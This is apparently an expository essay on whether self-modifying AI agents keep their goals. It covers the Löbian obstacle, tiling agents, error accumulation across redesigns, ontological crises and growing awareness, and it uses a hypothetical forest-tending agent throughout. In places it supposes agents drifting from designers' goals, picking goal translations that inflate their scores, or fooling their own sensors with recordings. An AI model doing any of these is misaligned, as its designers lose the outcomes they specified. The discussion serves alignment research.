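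The drawback is that the machine must ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may never be able to prove that some good rewrites are improvements, however long it searches. Schmidhuber seems to dismiss this problem too quickly, because he thinks humans couldn't do much in such cases either. Engineers often adopt improvements they can't prove, and a less strict rival could overtake a machine that refused to.

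A proof is also reliable only if its axioms are correct. If the forest agent interprets "oak" differently from its designers, it can correctly prove that a rewrite will raise its score and still lose the oaks they cared about.

### Judging a smarter successor

If the agent has no proof, it can't instead work out what a much smarter successor would do in each situation. The online reference entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers chose to run it without knowing which moves it would make. They knew how it searched through possible moves, which justified the more abstract belief that it was trying to win and was good at it.

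The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares apply this idea to self-improving agents. An agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. An agent building a smarter successor therefore has to reason about it in general terms, such as "my successor will act only when it has good grounds to think the action helps the forest". Fallenstein and Soares call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

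Fallenstein and Soares's "Vingean Reflection" argues that the usual framework of maximising expected utility doesn't capture how an agent reasons about a successor smarter than itself. For example, the "realistic" agent in the model from Everitt and colleagues rejects bad successors because it foresees what each would do after every possible observation, but no real agent could foresee that about a mind much better than its own.

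### The Löbian obstacle

An agent might still prove something general about its successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that approve successors with the same goals and a very similar design, which then approve similar successors in turn. They call these agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to the most straightforward way of building one.

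Suppose the forest agent and its successor both use a formal system T, and each takes an action only after proving in T that the action is good for the forest. The agent wants to prove that everything its successor does will be good. It might reason as follows:

1. If the successor takes an action, T proves that the action is good.
2. If T proves that an action is good, the action is good.
3. So if the successor takes an action, the action is good.

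The agent can read its successor's code to check that the successor will act only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action serves the agent's goals. The agent must also show that any action T proves to serve those goals really does serve them. This assumption seems harmless, since the agent relies on T for its own decisions. But the agent has to prove it within T, and for all actions at once, because it can't list what a smarter successor might do.

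Löb's theorem says that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. Logicians write □P for "T proves P" and ⊢ for "proves", which gives:

If T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

Now let P be "burning down the forest is good". If T could prove step 2 for every action, it could prove it for this one, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove P. The same argument works for any other action, so an agent whose system could prove in this way that whatever it proves is true would approve anything.

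The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. Assume that T proves □P → P, and reason inside T:

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves "if T proves L, then P", because L is equivalent to that.
2. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that T proves L.
3. Together, these two results mean that T proves P.
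4. By the assumption, P follows. So if T proves L, then P.
5. The conclusion of step 4 is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
6. T can check that proof too, and by step 4 it proves P.

None of this shows that the successor is dangerous. T may be sound, and designers who believe it is may be right to trust both agents. But an agent that insists on a proof would refuse to build even an exact copy of itself. The obstacle therefore threatens the agent's ability to improve more than its goal, unless the agent gives up on proof to make progress.

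The agent can get around the obstacle once by using a stronger system than its successor. Let T₁ be T with the extra axiom that whatever T proves is true. An agent using T₁ can prove step 2 for a successor that uses T. But that successor can't do the same for another agent using T, only for one using a weaker system. Adding such an axiom a hundred times in turn gives T₁₀₀, and an agent that starts there can begin a chain of a hundred approved successors, the last of which uses T. Each successor would be able to prove less than the one before, even if it were faster and better informed.

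Schmidhuber's Gödel machine faces a version of this problem. Doubling the speed of its proof searcher is valuable only if the proofs it finds lead to good rewrites of its code. To establish that in general, the machine would have to prove that its own axioms are sound.

### Partial remedies

In the tiling work, Fallenstein devised one remedy that adds an unspecified whole number κ to the axioms. Roughly, if a successor proves that the forest will be safe for κ generations, its parent may conclude that the forest will be safe for κ − 1. Because κ never takes a particular value, parent and successor can use the same axioms, and the system no longer gets visibly weaker down the chain. A mathematician outside the system can show that the axioms are sound whatever κ is. The agents can't prove this themselves, because Löb's theorem would then apply again. They therefore have a guarantee for κ generations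 but no proof that the forest will be safe for every generation.

A forest agent would have to reason with probabilities, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff have only a crude extension of their methods to agents that do. Fallenstein and Soares also doubt that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. In 2015 they defended proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning, and hoped that work on it would lead to more realistic methods. In a 2016 document on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, a MIRI researcher wrote that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, though they would still have to manage uncertainty about things they lacked the time to deduce.

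Logical induction, which MIRI researchers published in 2016, is a theory of that kind of uncertainty. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them, and revises those probabilities as it computes for longer. In the long run it comes to trust its later self, so if it learns that its later self will assign a statement a probability of at least 90%, it will assign the statement roughly 90% or more now. This trust doesn't require a proof that the later self is always right, so it avoids the Löbian obstacle. But the theory doesn't limit how long it takes for the trust to become good enough, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The theory also covers only beliefs, not how an agent should choose a successor.

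Later work on tiling does deal with choices. The working note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines a proof which assumes that the agent knows its future self will choose the best action. If the agent is slightly wrong about this, the error carries through to the final result without growing. The note states that this doesn't guarantee tiling. The obstacle disappears only if the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, across all the ways the agent might modify itself.

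Some critics have considered the Löbian obstacle a distraction, since engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs even though no method works for all programs. In the same spirit, Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that if every change a program makes to itself must carry a proof, people can prove properties of the whole system even as it changes. The forest agent might use this method to guarantee that no redesign edits the species list. That would protect the specification, which was already the easiest part to protect. To protect the interpretation in the same way, someone would first have to formally define what counts as an oak.

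### When the agent makes small mistakes

A real agent will probably accept designs it can't prove are safe, and it will sometimes make slightly wrong choices. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) ask whether small mistakes stay small. They start from a version of Everitt and colleagues' model in which the agent chooses, at each step, the complete policy it will follow at the next one.

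The paper considers four imperfections. The agent may choose slightly suboptimal actions, have a slightly wrong utility function, make slightly wrong predictions, or discount the future too steeply. For the first three, a number ε limits the size of the error. With the discount factor γ = 0.9 from the chess example and ε = 0.01, these are the limits on the loss, out of a possible total of 10:

| Imperfection | Limit on the loss | Does self-modification make it grow? |
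|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε worse than the best | 0.01 at first, rising to 10 | Yes |
| Utility function wrong by up to ε per step | 0.2 | No |
| Predictions wrong by up to ε in probability | about 1.65 | No |
| Discounting too steep | depends on the size of the mistake | No |

The agent still optimises perfectly, so the error in its utility function doesn't grow. It protects the wrong function as carefully as it would have protected the right one. Its designers lose something at every step, but the loss per step doesn't increase as the agent rewrites itself.

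Imperfect choice is different. A loss at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ as much when the agent judges it from the first step. An agent that may fall short by ε at the start can therefore choose a chain of successors that later falls short by much more:

largest expected loss from step t onwards = ε ÷ γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

In the example, the limit is about 0.1 by step 23 and about 1 by step 45. By step 67, the agent can lose everything it could still have gained.

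Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. It follows each policy for one step, then switches to the next. With the numbers above, the agent looks after the forest perfectly under its first 66 policies and neglects it completely under all the later ones. That permanent neglect lowers the score calculated at the first step by just under 0.01 points, so the first policy still counts as nearly optimal. An agent that couldn't rewrite itself would have the same decision procedure at step 67 as at step 1, and its choices would still be within 0.01 points of the best.

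The paper calls this exponential deterioration, but in the example the agent accepts one enormous loss because discounting makes it look small, rather than making many small mistakes. With the yearly factor of 0.9999993 from the previous section and the same tolerance of a thousandth of the possible total, the limit would allow a total loss only after about ten million years. Designers could slow the deterioration by making the agent more patient. But they may have added the discount factor only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation, in which case they will care about losses to which the agent gave almost no weight.

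These are worst cases, and the paper doesn't claim that every imperfect agent would do so badly. It leaves open whether an agent that knew how error-prone it was would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. The more reassuring results assume that the agent's predictions are nearly right after every possible history, so they don't cover the discoveries most likely to disturb a goal.

The model also treats self-modification as a separate kind of action, with no direct effect on the world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in their survey *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of the world it reasons about has no clean boundary with its environment. The forest agent might modify its own mind by altering the factory that makes its processors, or by persuading the engineers who maintain it to change it, without ever treating this as a redesign.

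### A million redesigns

Suppose instead that each redesign carries some small chance p of changing the goal, and that these risks are independent. The chance that the goal survives n redesigns is then:

(1 − p)ⁿ

For an agent's original goal to have a 99% chance of surviving a million redesigns, the risk p that each redesign changes the goal must be about 0.01 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 in 100 million. If p were 1 in a million, the goal would have only a 37% chance of surviving.

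Testing could hardly establish such a low risk. To be 95% confident from tests alone that the risk is below 1 in 100 million, the agent would need about 300 million trial redesigns without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the real redesigns, including those made by successors that don't exist yet. This is a good reason to want proofs, even though a proof can rest on a false axiom.

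The agent can relax this requirement by redesigning itself less often or by reversing accidental changes to its goals. If it redesigns itself only a hundred times, it can tolerate a risk of 1 in 10,000 each time. If it detects and reverses 999 out of every 1,000 accidental changes, it can get through a million redesigns with a risk of 1 in 100,000 each time before correction. A single superintelligence could keep an old version of itself to check for such changes, but the old version would have to judge a smarter mind, which brings back the problem of Vingean reflection.

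The risk may also fall as the agent gets better at redesigning itself. If the first redesign carries a risk of 0.5% and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 1% however many there are. The risks of different redesigns may not be independent either. Suppose the agent uses one checking method throughout, with a 99% chance that the method is perfect and a 1% chance that it has a flaw which will eventually let a change through. The goal then has at least a 99% chance of surviving any number of redesigns. In that case most of the risk comes from the choice of method, so the agent should spend its effort on that choice.

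### Would its goals settle down?

Some people expect the risk to fall for a different reason. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that AIs which modify themselves for long enough will probably reach a "reflective equilibrium", in which their core preferences stop changing or change only in minor ways. Such an agent would be reflectively stable, meaning it would keep its goals after examining them, even though it could change them.

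The argument is that an AI that looks for faults in itself will still preserve its goals. Suppose it wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. If it finds that it keeps making wrong predictions about biology, it will fix the fault, because better predictions help with almost any goal. If it notices that it wants giant cheesecakes, it has nothing to fix, because wanting them leads to more of them.

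This argument is better at explaining why an AI would stay in equilibrium than how it would get there. An agent with several competing drives might keep repeating the same cycle of changes. Ambition might lead it to strengthen its curiosity, curiosity might lead it to loosen its attachments, and the resulting loneliness might bring the ambition back. As argued in the previous section, a drive that protects itself tends to last once it appears, so the cycle would probably end if the agent ever acquired such a drive. The prediction also assumes that the agent can carry out the changes it intends. An agent that makes random mistakes when it edits itself could drift even if it wanted to stay exactly as it is.

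If Anyone Builds It suggests that small differences early on could lead to very different final goals, and compares this with people who trace their whole outlook to one thought they had at the age of six. For example, an AI might start with some curiosity and remove it after learning to calculate directly which experiments are worth doing. It might not value curiosity for its own sake, as humans tend to. So even if the prediction that an AI's goals will settle is right, the designers' goals could be lost before that happens.

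It would also be hard to tell whether an agent's goals had stopped changing for good. Suppose an observer starts by treating every probability of a goal change per redesign as equally likely, then sees a thousand redesigns without a change. She should give only about a 0.1% chance that the next million will pass without one. To be more confident, she would need to understand why the goals had stopped changing.

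An agent that simply accepts whatever its formula implies has no reason to revise its goal when it meets a possibility it hadn't considered. But another agent may have preferences that conflict with the result, as when a person finds that a principle has a repugnant consequence. In that case its equilibrium covered only the cases it had thought about, and a new one could unsettle it. An agent open to moral arguments has a similar difficulty, because it can't know how it will respond to an argument that nobody has invented yet.

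*If Anyone Builds It* mentions two ways to extend the standard theory that would cover some of these changes. An agent can be uncertain about its own utility function, as when someone who thinks they love orange juice tries more brands and finds that they dislike most of them. It can also have preferences about how its preferences should change. In either case, the agent's judgments could keep changing while the rule governing them stayed fixed, so an observer who looked only at the judgments might wrongly conclude that the agent had never settled on stable goals.

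An agent has more trouble keeping its goal when it discovers that the concepts defining that goal don't fit the world. Even if the agent has been content with it through a million redesigns, it must then choose how to restate the goal in new concepts. Two copies of the agent might make the relevant discoveries in a different order, choose different restatements, and each endorse its own.

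## What happens to a goal when the agent's picture of the world proves wrong?

An agent could redesign itself without error and still lose its goal by learning something new about the world. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains coins, sofas and pets, and its utility function takes a list of such objects as input. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function returns an error because it receives particles instead of coins, and the robot crashes.

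A crash does little harm, but LessWrong's reference page *Ontological Crisis* says that an agent might instead re-evaluate its preferences in a dangerous way, and that people might not notice until something went wrong.

The argument for goal preservation doesn't help an agent choose how to restate its goal. That argument relies on the present utility function to score the options, and in an ontological crisis that function gives no scores.

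### Translating the goal

De Blanc proposes that the agent work out which old states each new state resembles, and give the new state the utility of those old states.

He applies this to simple models with a finite set of states that the agent can't observe directly. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to another state with a probability that depends on the action, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. The possible actions and readings stay the same when the agent changes models.

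The translation is a map, φ, that gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. If φ matches a new state to old state A with probability 0.7 and to old state B with probability 0.3, the new state's utility is 0.7 × U(A) + 0.3 × U(B). In general:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(a | s) × U_old(a), summed over the old states a

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on how the two models are built, and not on what anyone calls their states. If the models are identical apart from their labels, φ should match them exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close. To turn this into something a computer can measure, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, and asks how well each model can simulate the other. Simulating the new model with the old one takes four steps:

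1. Start in a new state and use φ to translate it into old states.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Use φ⁻¹ to translate that prediction into new states.
4. Compare it with the new model's own prediction.

The same test runs in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings after translation.

For the comparison he uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution, Q, approximates another, P:

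D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the distributions match. If the new model gives a result a probability of 100% and the translated prediction gives it 90%, the divergence is ln(1 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.11. If the translated prediction gives it 50%, the divergence is about 0.69. At zero the divergence is infinite, so a good translation can't rule out any result that is possible under the new model. The best pair of maps is the one with the lowest total divergence over all states and actions.

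### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It got stuck in several places, and he reports the best map from ten runs. The first three columns below describe that map and his own goal. He tries no other goal, but anyone can read the scores for a different one off his printed matrix. The last column gives those scores for the goal "stand in the third cell".

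| New cell | Matching old cells | Score for "right end" | Score for "third cell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end stays the same, as most people would expect. But an agent whose goal was to stand in the third cell now gives its top score to the fourth cell and only half that score to the cell that is actually third.

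In the old four-cell corridor, the third cell from the left was also the second from the right. In the new five-cell corridor these are different cells, and the map mostly matches the old third cell to the new fourth, because both are just left of the end cell. The designers' reason for choosing the third cell does not affect the map.

The translation also makes the goal easier to achieve. The agent has to move at every step unless it is against an end wall, so in the old model it could occupy the third cell at most half the time, for an average score of 0.5. In the new model it can shuttle between cells three and four and average about 0.75. It still can't occupy the third cell more than half the time, and the whole gain comes from the half credit it now gets for cell four. An agent that could choose between several translations might therefore be tempted to pick the one that gives it the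 highest score, and it has no working utility function to judge that choice by.

The map is also less accurate in the middle of the corridor than at the ends. If the agent moves right from the new middle cell, the new model predicts with certainty that it will reach cell four. When the prediction is passed through the old model and back, the probability of cell four is only about 36%, and that of the right end is about 50%. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the old model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends, but the middle cell comes back as itself only about 28% of the time.

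The 2018 blog post *Ontological Crises* criticizes writers on this subject for usually choosing examples where people can easily see how they would want the crisis to end. The goal "Stand at the right end" is one such example, but changing a single word is enough to remove the obvious answer, even in a corridor of five cells.

### What the method can't do yet

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it takes too much computation for large models. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, and agents that replace their sensors or motors. The forest agent would run into all of these within a few redesigns.

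He also suggests translating the utility function in advance. The programmers would write it for one model that they understand, and a program would translate it into a family of other models before anyone switched the agent on. The agent would then have a utility function for whichever of these models it came to believe. But the programmers have to define the family, so a discovery outside it would still cause a crisis, and an agent is likely to make such discoveries after a million years of physics.

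He also suggests using a single large model and giving utilities to only some of its states, leaving the agent to generalise to the rest, as a person learns what "fair" means from a few cases. The agent would still need a rule for generalising, and different rules that fit the same examples would give different utilities to the remaining states.

### Possibilities the agent never considered

In an ontological crisis, an agent's old states disappear from its model of the world. Often an agent instead keeps its old states and discovers new ones. Economists and philosophers call this growing awareness, and they have studied it in much more detail than ontological crises.

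The standard theory of learning has no room for it. A Bayesian agent that learns A revises its probability for B by this rule:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) ÷ P(A)

The rule removes the states that A excludes and scales up the ones that remain. It can't raise a probability that starts at zero or add a state that was never on the list. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010) note in *Reverse Bayesianism* that the Bayesian's universe shrinks with each piece of news, while people's universe often grows in ordinary experience.

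They build the list of states from the acts an agent can perform and the consequences it can imagine. Each state specifies what every act would lead to. If the forest agent can patrol or spray, and the oaks can live or die, there are 2² = 4 states. In one of them, the oaks live if the agent patrols and die if it sprays. If the agent then realises that the oaks might also hybridise with a designed tree, there are three consequences and 3² = 9 states. If it instead discovers a third act, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two.

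Under Karni and Vierø's rule for revising beliefs, the old states keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the forest agent gives a probability of 0.6 to no beetles next year, 0.3 to a few and 0.1 to a plague. Then it thinks of a fourth possibility, a fungus that mimics beetle damage, and gives it 0.2. The other three drop to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, still in the ratio 6:3:1. The theory doesn't determine the 0.2, but Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's starting probabilities either. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the theory to discoveries that also rule out some of the old states.

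In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson deny that rationality requires fixed ratios. In their example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests something that hadn't occurred to you, that they might be planning your birthday party. You should now think an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, because the party would also explain what you saw. Learning about the fungus could change the forest agent's ratios in the same way if the agent had already found damaged bark, since the damage would no longer be good evidence of beetles.

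*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes such cases with a more general rule that combines growing awareness with ordinary Bayesian updating. Steele and Stefánsson consider splitting the change into these two steps but find it artificial, because nothing that would count as learning happens between them. They think the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same only when the new possibility isn't evidence for one old possibility over another.

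This dispute is about beliefs. An agent can drastically revise its beliefs about beetles without caring any less about oaks. Its values are at risk only if growing awareness also changes its utilities.

### What is a new outcome worth?

Karni and Vierø connect the agent's old and new preferences with an axiom they call "invariant risk preferences". It requires the agent to rank gambles over the old consequences exactly as it did before. From this and the standard axioms of expected utility, they prove that the new utility function, U*, extends the old one:

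U*(p) = U(p), for every gamble p over the old consequences

The equation does not cover gambles that include a new consequence. Suppose the forest agent assigns a utility of 1 to a thriving forest and 0 to a dead one, and then conceives of a third outcome, in which it copies the forest to another planet and clears the original for its minerals. An agent that assigns this outcome 2 will start clearing the forest as soon as it can, while one that assigns it −1 never will. Both utility functions extend the old one without changing any of its preferences, so two agents that started with the same preferences could keep them all and still treat the forest in opposite ways.

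How often this happens depends on what the agent discovers. Karni and Vierø distinguish three kinds of discovery:

- **A new consequence.** Columbus could list drowning, turning back and reaching India among the possible results of his voyage, but not the discovery of a new continent.
- **A new act.** In 1942 Enrico Fermi produced the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. It was a new way to get electricity and explosions, which people already knew about.
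- **A new link between known acts and consequences.** French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever.

A discovery leaves the utility function incomplete only if it introduces a new kind of outcome. If the forest agent invents a better fungicide or finds out that its firebreaks spread seeds, its old utilities already cover the results. Much of what it learns will probably be like this. But an invention like the manufactured oak is itself a new outcome, which the old utilities don't cover.

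Even the fixed part of the utility function is only assumed to be fixed. Karni and Vierø don't derive the axiom from more basic assumptions, and *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that economists who study games between partly unaware players assume it implicitly. The assumption is plausible for an outcome that the agent had described in full detail. But "the oaks survive" may turn out to cover two outcomes, one in which the surviving trees descend from oaks and one in which they only have the right genome. If the agent valued the undivided outcome at 0.9, that value is consistent with now giving 0.9 to each part, but also with giving 1 to the first and 0 to the second, if the agent thinks the first is nine times as likely.

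The same paper on disclosure raises a problem that a solitary agent wouldn't have. Another party may serve its own interests by choosing which possibilities to reveal. A mining company that wanted the forest's minerals could be the first to mention the copy on another planet, and describe it in the most attractive terms.

### Can an agent prepare for what it can't foresee?

An agent can at least know that its list is incomplete. It can reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", which researchers call a catch-all, and give that a utility too. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) uses a similar device: the agent has placeholder propositions, and a discovery replaces some of them with real ones. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) cites later work by Karni and Vierø on agents that are aware of their own unawareness.

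A catch-all can make an agent cautious before it explores. Suppose the forest agent expects its present methods to score 0.9. It expects a new gene-editing method to score 0.95 if nothing unforeseen happens, but gives a 10% chance to something unforeseen, which it values at −1. The new method is then worth 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.755, so the agent keeps its present methods. But the −1 is a guess, and the agent need not keep that value once it finds out what the unforeseen thing is.

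Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's ends as given, but they propose one constraint on its preferences, which they call Preference Awareness Reflection. An agent shouldn't expect to reverse its preference between two actions if the only change in the meantime is that it becomes more aware. If the forest agent expects that a century of exploring will lead it to prefer moving the forest to guarding it, it should already prefer moving it. Otherwise it would be willing to give something up now to stop its later self from moving the forest, even though that self will know more.

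The principle constrains only what the agent can predict. An agent could satisfy it and then make a discovery that reverses its preferences, as long as it hadn't expected the reversal. Steele and Stefánsson also exclude experiences that transform an agent's fundamental values, and suggest that experiments with hallucinogenic drugs or planetary-scale geoengineering might do this. The exclusion is sensible, but it removes the cases that matter most here. To apply the principle, the forest agent must already know whether a century of exploring would inform its values (learning) or replace them (value drift).

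None of these theories lets an agent drop a concept. Steele and Stefánsson assume that awareness only grows, and they suspect that replacing old concepts with better ones would be a "radical departure" from what decision theory was designed to capture. So an agent that gains new concepts can use these theories to keep its old preferences, but one that has to discard its old concepts still faces the translation problem.

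### Goals about sensor readings

An agent could avoid ontological crises if its utility function referred only to its percepts, the readings from its sensors. A camera outputs the same string of numbers whether the world consists of atoms or quantum fields. De Blanc gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter that tries to maximise the values arriving in its reward channel.

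An agent with a percept-based goal no longer cares about the forest itself. If it wants its cameras to register 400 species a year, it can do this much more easily by showing them recordings. De Blanc rejects percept-based goals because the people who build an agent want it to change the world, and its readings are only a proxy for those changes.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) aims to prevent this kind of self-delusion. The agent learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and the designers write specifications that pick out the relevant objects in that model. An agent with a specification for oaks would then care about the trees in its model and gain nothing by fooling its cameras. But if a later model contains nothing that fits the description of an oak, the agent is in an ontological crisis again.

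Percept-based goals may not even be safe from crises over long periods. They are stable only as long as the set of possible readings stays the same, and an agent that rebuilds itself will change that set. The forest agent might swap its cameras for instruments that sample DNA from the air, and its utility function would then assign no value to the new readings. It could keep one old camera running so that its goal still applied, but it would have to maintain that camera for the next million years.

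### How people cope

Dai doubts that people have ever solved this problem, even though their picture of the world has been overturned many times. He argues that in everyday thinking, people treat pain as if it were a label attached to a person. Physics contains no such labels, and nobody can say which movements of particles amount to pain. People have kept their old model and old values instead of translating their concern about pain into the language of physics, and they use physics only for particular predictions, such as where a rocket will land.

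This works well as long as the old model is good enough for ordinary life. Dai doesn't expect it to survive a future in which people have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds. One commenter on the post imagines someone who wants to weigh everyone's views equally once people can upload their minds. If one person makes a thousand copies of herself, "everyone" could include a thousand more people or none. A superintelligence that patched its old model would have the same difficulty, and would meet such cases sooner because it would create many of them itself.

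The standard example of a person in an ontological crisis, which LessWrong's reference page also uses, is a believer who loses faith in God. Dai thinks this hardly counts, because a world of people and matter is just a world of gods, people and matter with the number of gods set to zero. A commenter replies that the change could be larger than it looks. If a believer cares above all about avoiding God's displeasure, his other preferences have never determined any important choice, but they determine all of them once he stops believing. If so, removing one item from an agent's model of the world can completely change how it acts, even when its goal can still be translated into the new model.

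The essay *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* is more optimistic, arguing that people weather such crises remarkably well because their values are loose and their sense of self is fragile. This may be true, but people can recover from a crisis without keeping their original values. Someone who loses her faith can build a good life on other principles, although her former self might be appalled by the result. A designer who wanted an agent to keep functioning might copy this looseness, but one who wanted its goal to stay fixed would have to avoid it.

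Dai also takes seriously the possibility that human values have no principled translation. People's everyday model of the world did not evolve to fit particle physics, so there may be no reason to expect its categories to correspond to anything in a better model. A principled translation might exist for an artificial agent's values if its designers chose its concepts with later translation in mind.

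### Concepts that survive a change of theory

*Natural Latents* (2025) offers some guidance on which concepts to choose. A latent is something not directly observed that a model uses to explain observations. Two agents can make identical predictions while using quite different latents, a problem the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous. The paper examines when one agent's latents are guaranteed to translate into the other's.

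Its answer is a set of conditions. Roughly, the latent must account for everything that separate parts of the data have in common, and an observer must be able to work it out from any of those parts. The temperature of a well-mixed room comes close to meeting these conditions. You can measure it with a thermometer in any corner, and once you know it, measuring one corner tells you almost nothing more about another. The theorems still hold approximately when a latent meets the conditions only approximately, which matters because few real concepts would meet them exactly.

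This is encouraging for de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent. If its designers define temperature as whatever all the thermometers agree on, rather than in terms of the movement of atoms, quantum physics will probably contain something that fits the definition. *Natural Latents* also points to evidence that humans and AI systems tend to arrive at similar concepts, so a goal stated in those concepts may be more likely to survive than philosophers' examples suggest.

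The forest agent's goal is more vulnerable. At present, a tree with an oak's leaves nearly always has an oak's genome and ancestry too, so "oak" is probably close to a natural latent. But the guarantee applies to two models of the same environment, and the agent changes its environment. It could make "oak" ambiguous by planting manufactured oaks that have some of these features but not others, even without a new theory of biology.

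### What "the same goal" can mean

A translated goal should at least agree with the original wherever the old model was right. This test rules out bad translations, but it doesn't select a good one, since more than one can pass. In the corridor, "stand at the right end" passes. But for an agent that wanted the third cell, "third from the left" and "next to the right end" both pass, because both described the same cell in the old corridor.

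To choose between the two cells, the agent would need to know why anyone wanted it in the third cell. If the designers chose that cell because a lamp hung above it, the agent should look for the lamp. A utility function doesn't contain such reasons, so designers who want the agent to use them must store them separately, or store a mind that could supply them. The designers may also have had no reason, in which case neither cell is more faithful to the goal, and an agent that moves to either has kept its goal as well as possible.

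Errors can also build up from one translation to the next over a long period, as De Blanc's printed matrices show. Suppose an agent repeatedly changes its mind about whether the corridor has four cells or five, and each time uses the best map available to translate its latest version of the goal. After ten round trips between the two models, the goal of standing at the right end is almost exactly what it was. But the goal of standing in the third cell now gives 0.48 to the third cell and 0.43 to the second, so the agent hardly cares which of them it is in.

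The agent can avoid this by keeping its original goal and model and translating from those each time, instead of from its latest version. But by then the original model may be a very poor guide to the world. Translating the forest agent's first formula directly into the physics of the year one million might be like asking a medieval forester which quantum states he prefers. A series of short translations would be easier to check at each step, but errors would accumulate. The agent could do both and compare the results. Where they disagreed, it would know that its goal no longer determined a definite answer.

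## Can an agent keep the balance among its subgoals?

An agent can keep its utility function and still completely change how it divides its effort, because goal preservation covers only final goals. *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates this with a shopping trip. When you learn that the shop has run out of orange juice, you have less reason to go there, but you still like orange juice just as much. How much a surprise changes the balance among subgoals depends on the shape of the utility function.

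### One discovery, three utility functions

Here is a made-up example. Each year the forest agent divides 100 units of resources between fire protection and pest control. It buys *a* units of fire protection and *b* units of pest control, at a price of 1 each. Then it invents a drone that spots fires, and the price of fire protection falls to 0.01. Suppose one of these formulas describes how the two subgoals serve the forest:

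- U = √a + √b
- U = log(a) + log(b)
- U = −1/a − 1/b

In all three, more of either subgoal is better, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The three differ in how quickly that added value shrinks.

The agent has found the best division when its last unit of resources would do equally well in either use. If fire protection costs p, that means:

(gain from one more unit of a) ÷ p = gain from one more unit of b

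With square roots, the gain from one more unit of a is 1 ÷ (2√a), so the condition gives b = p²a. The agent spends pa on fire protection and p²a on pest control, so fire protection's share is 1 ÷ (1 + p). With logarithms, the gain is 1 ÷ a, so b = pa and the agent spends the same amount on both at any price. With reciprocals, the gain is 1 ÷ a², so b = √p × a and fire protection's share is √p ÷ (1 + √p).

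| Utility | Share on fire protection at price 1 | Share at price 0.01 | Units of a and b at price 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √a + √b | 50% | 99% | 9,901 and 0.99 |
| log(a) + log(b) | 50% | 50% | 5,000 and 50 |
| −1/a − 1/b | 50% | 9% | 909 and 91 |

With square roots, plenty of one thing makes up for a lack of the other, so the agent puts most of its resources into the cheaper one. With reciprocals it can't, so the agent spends most of the savings from cheaper fire protection on pest control. Among functions that add a value for a to a value for b, only logarithms (with any weights) keep the shares of spending fixed whichever price changes. Even then, the agent gets a hundred times as much fire protection as pest control. If the designers had wanted equal amounts of both, the agent would have to spend about 1% of its resources on fire protection.

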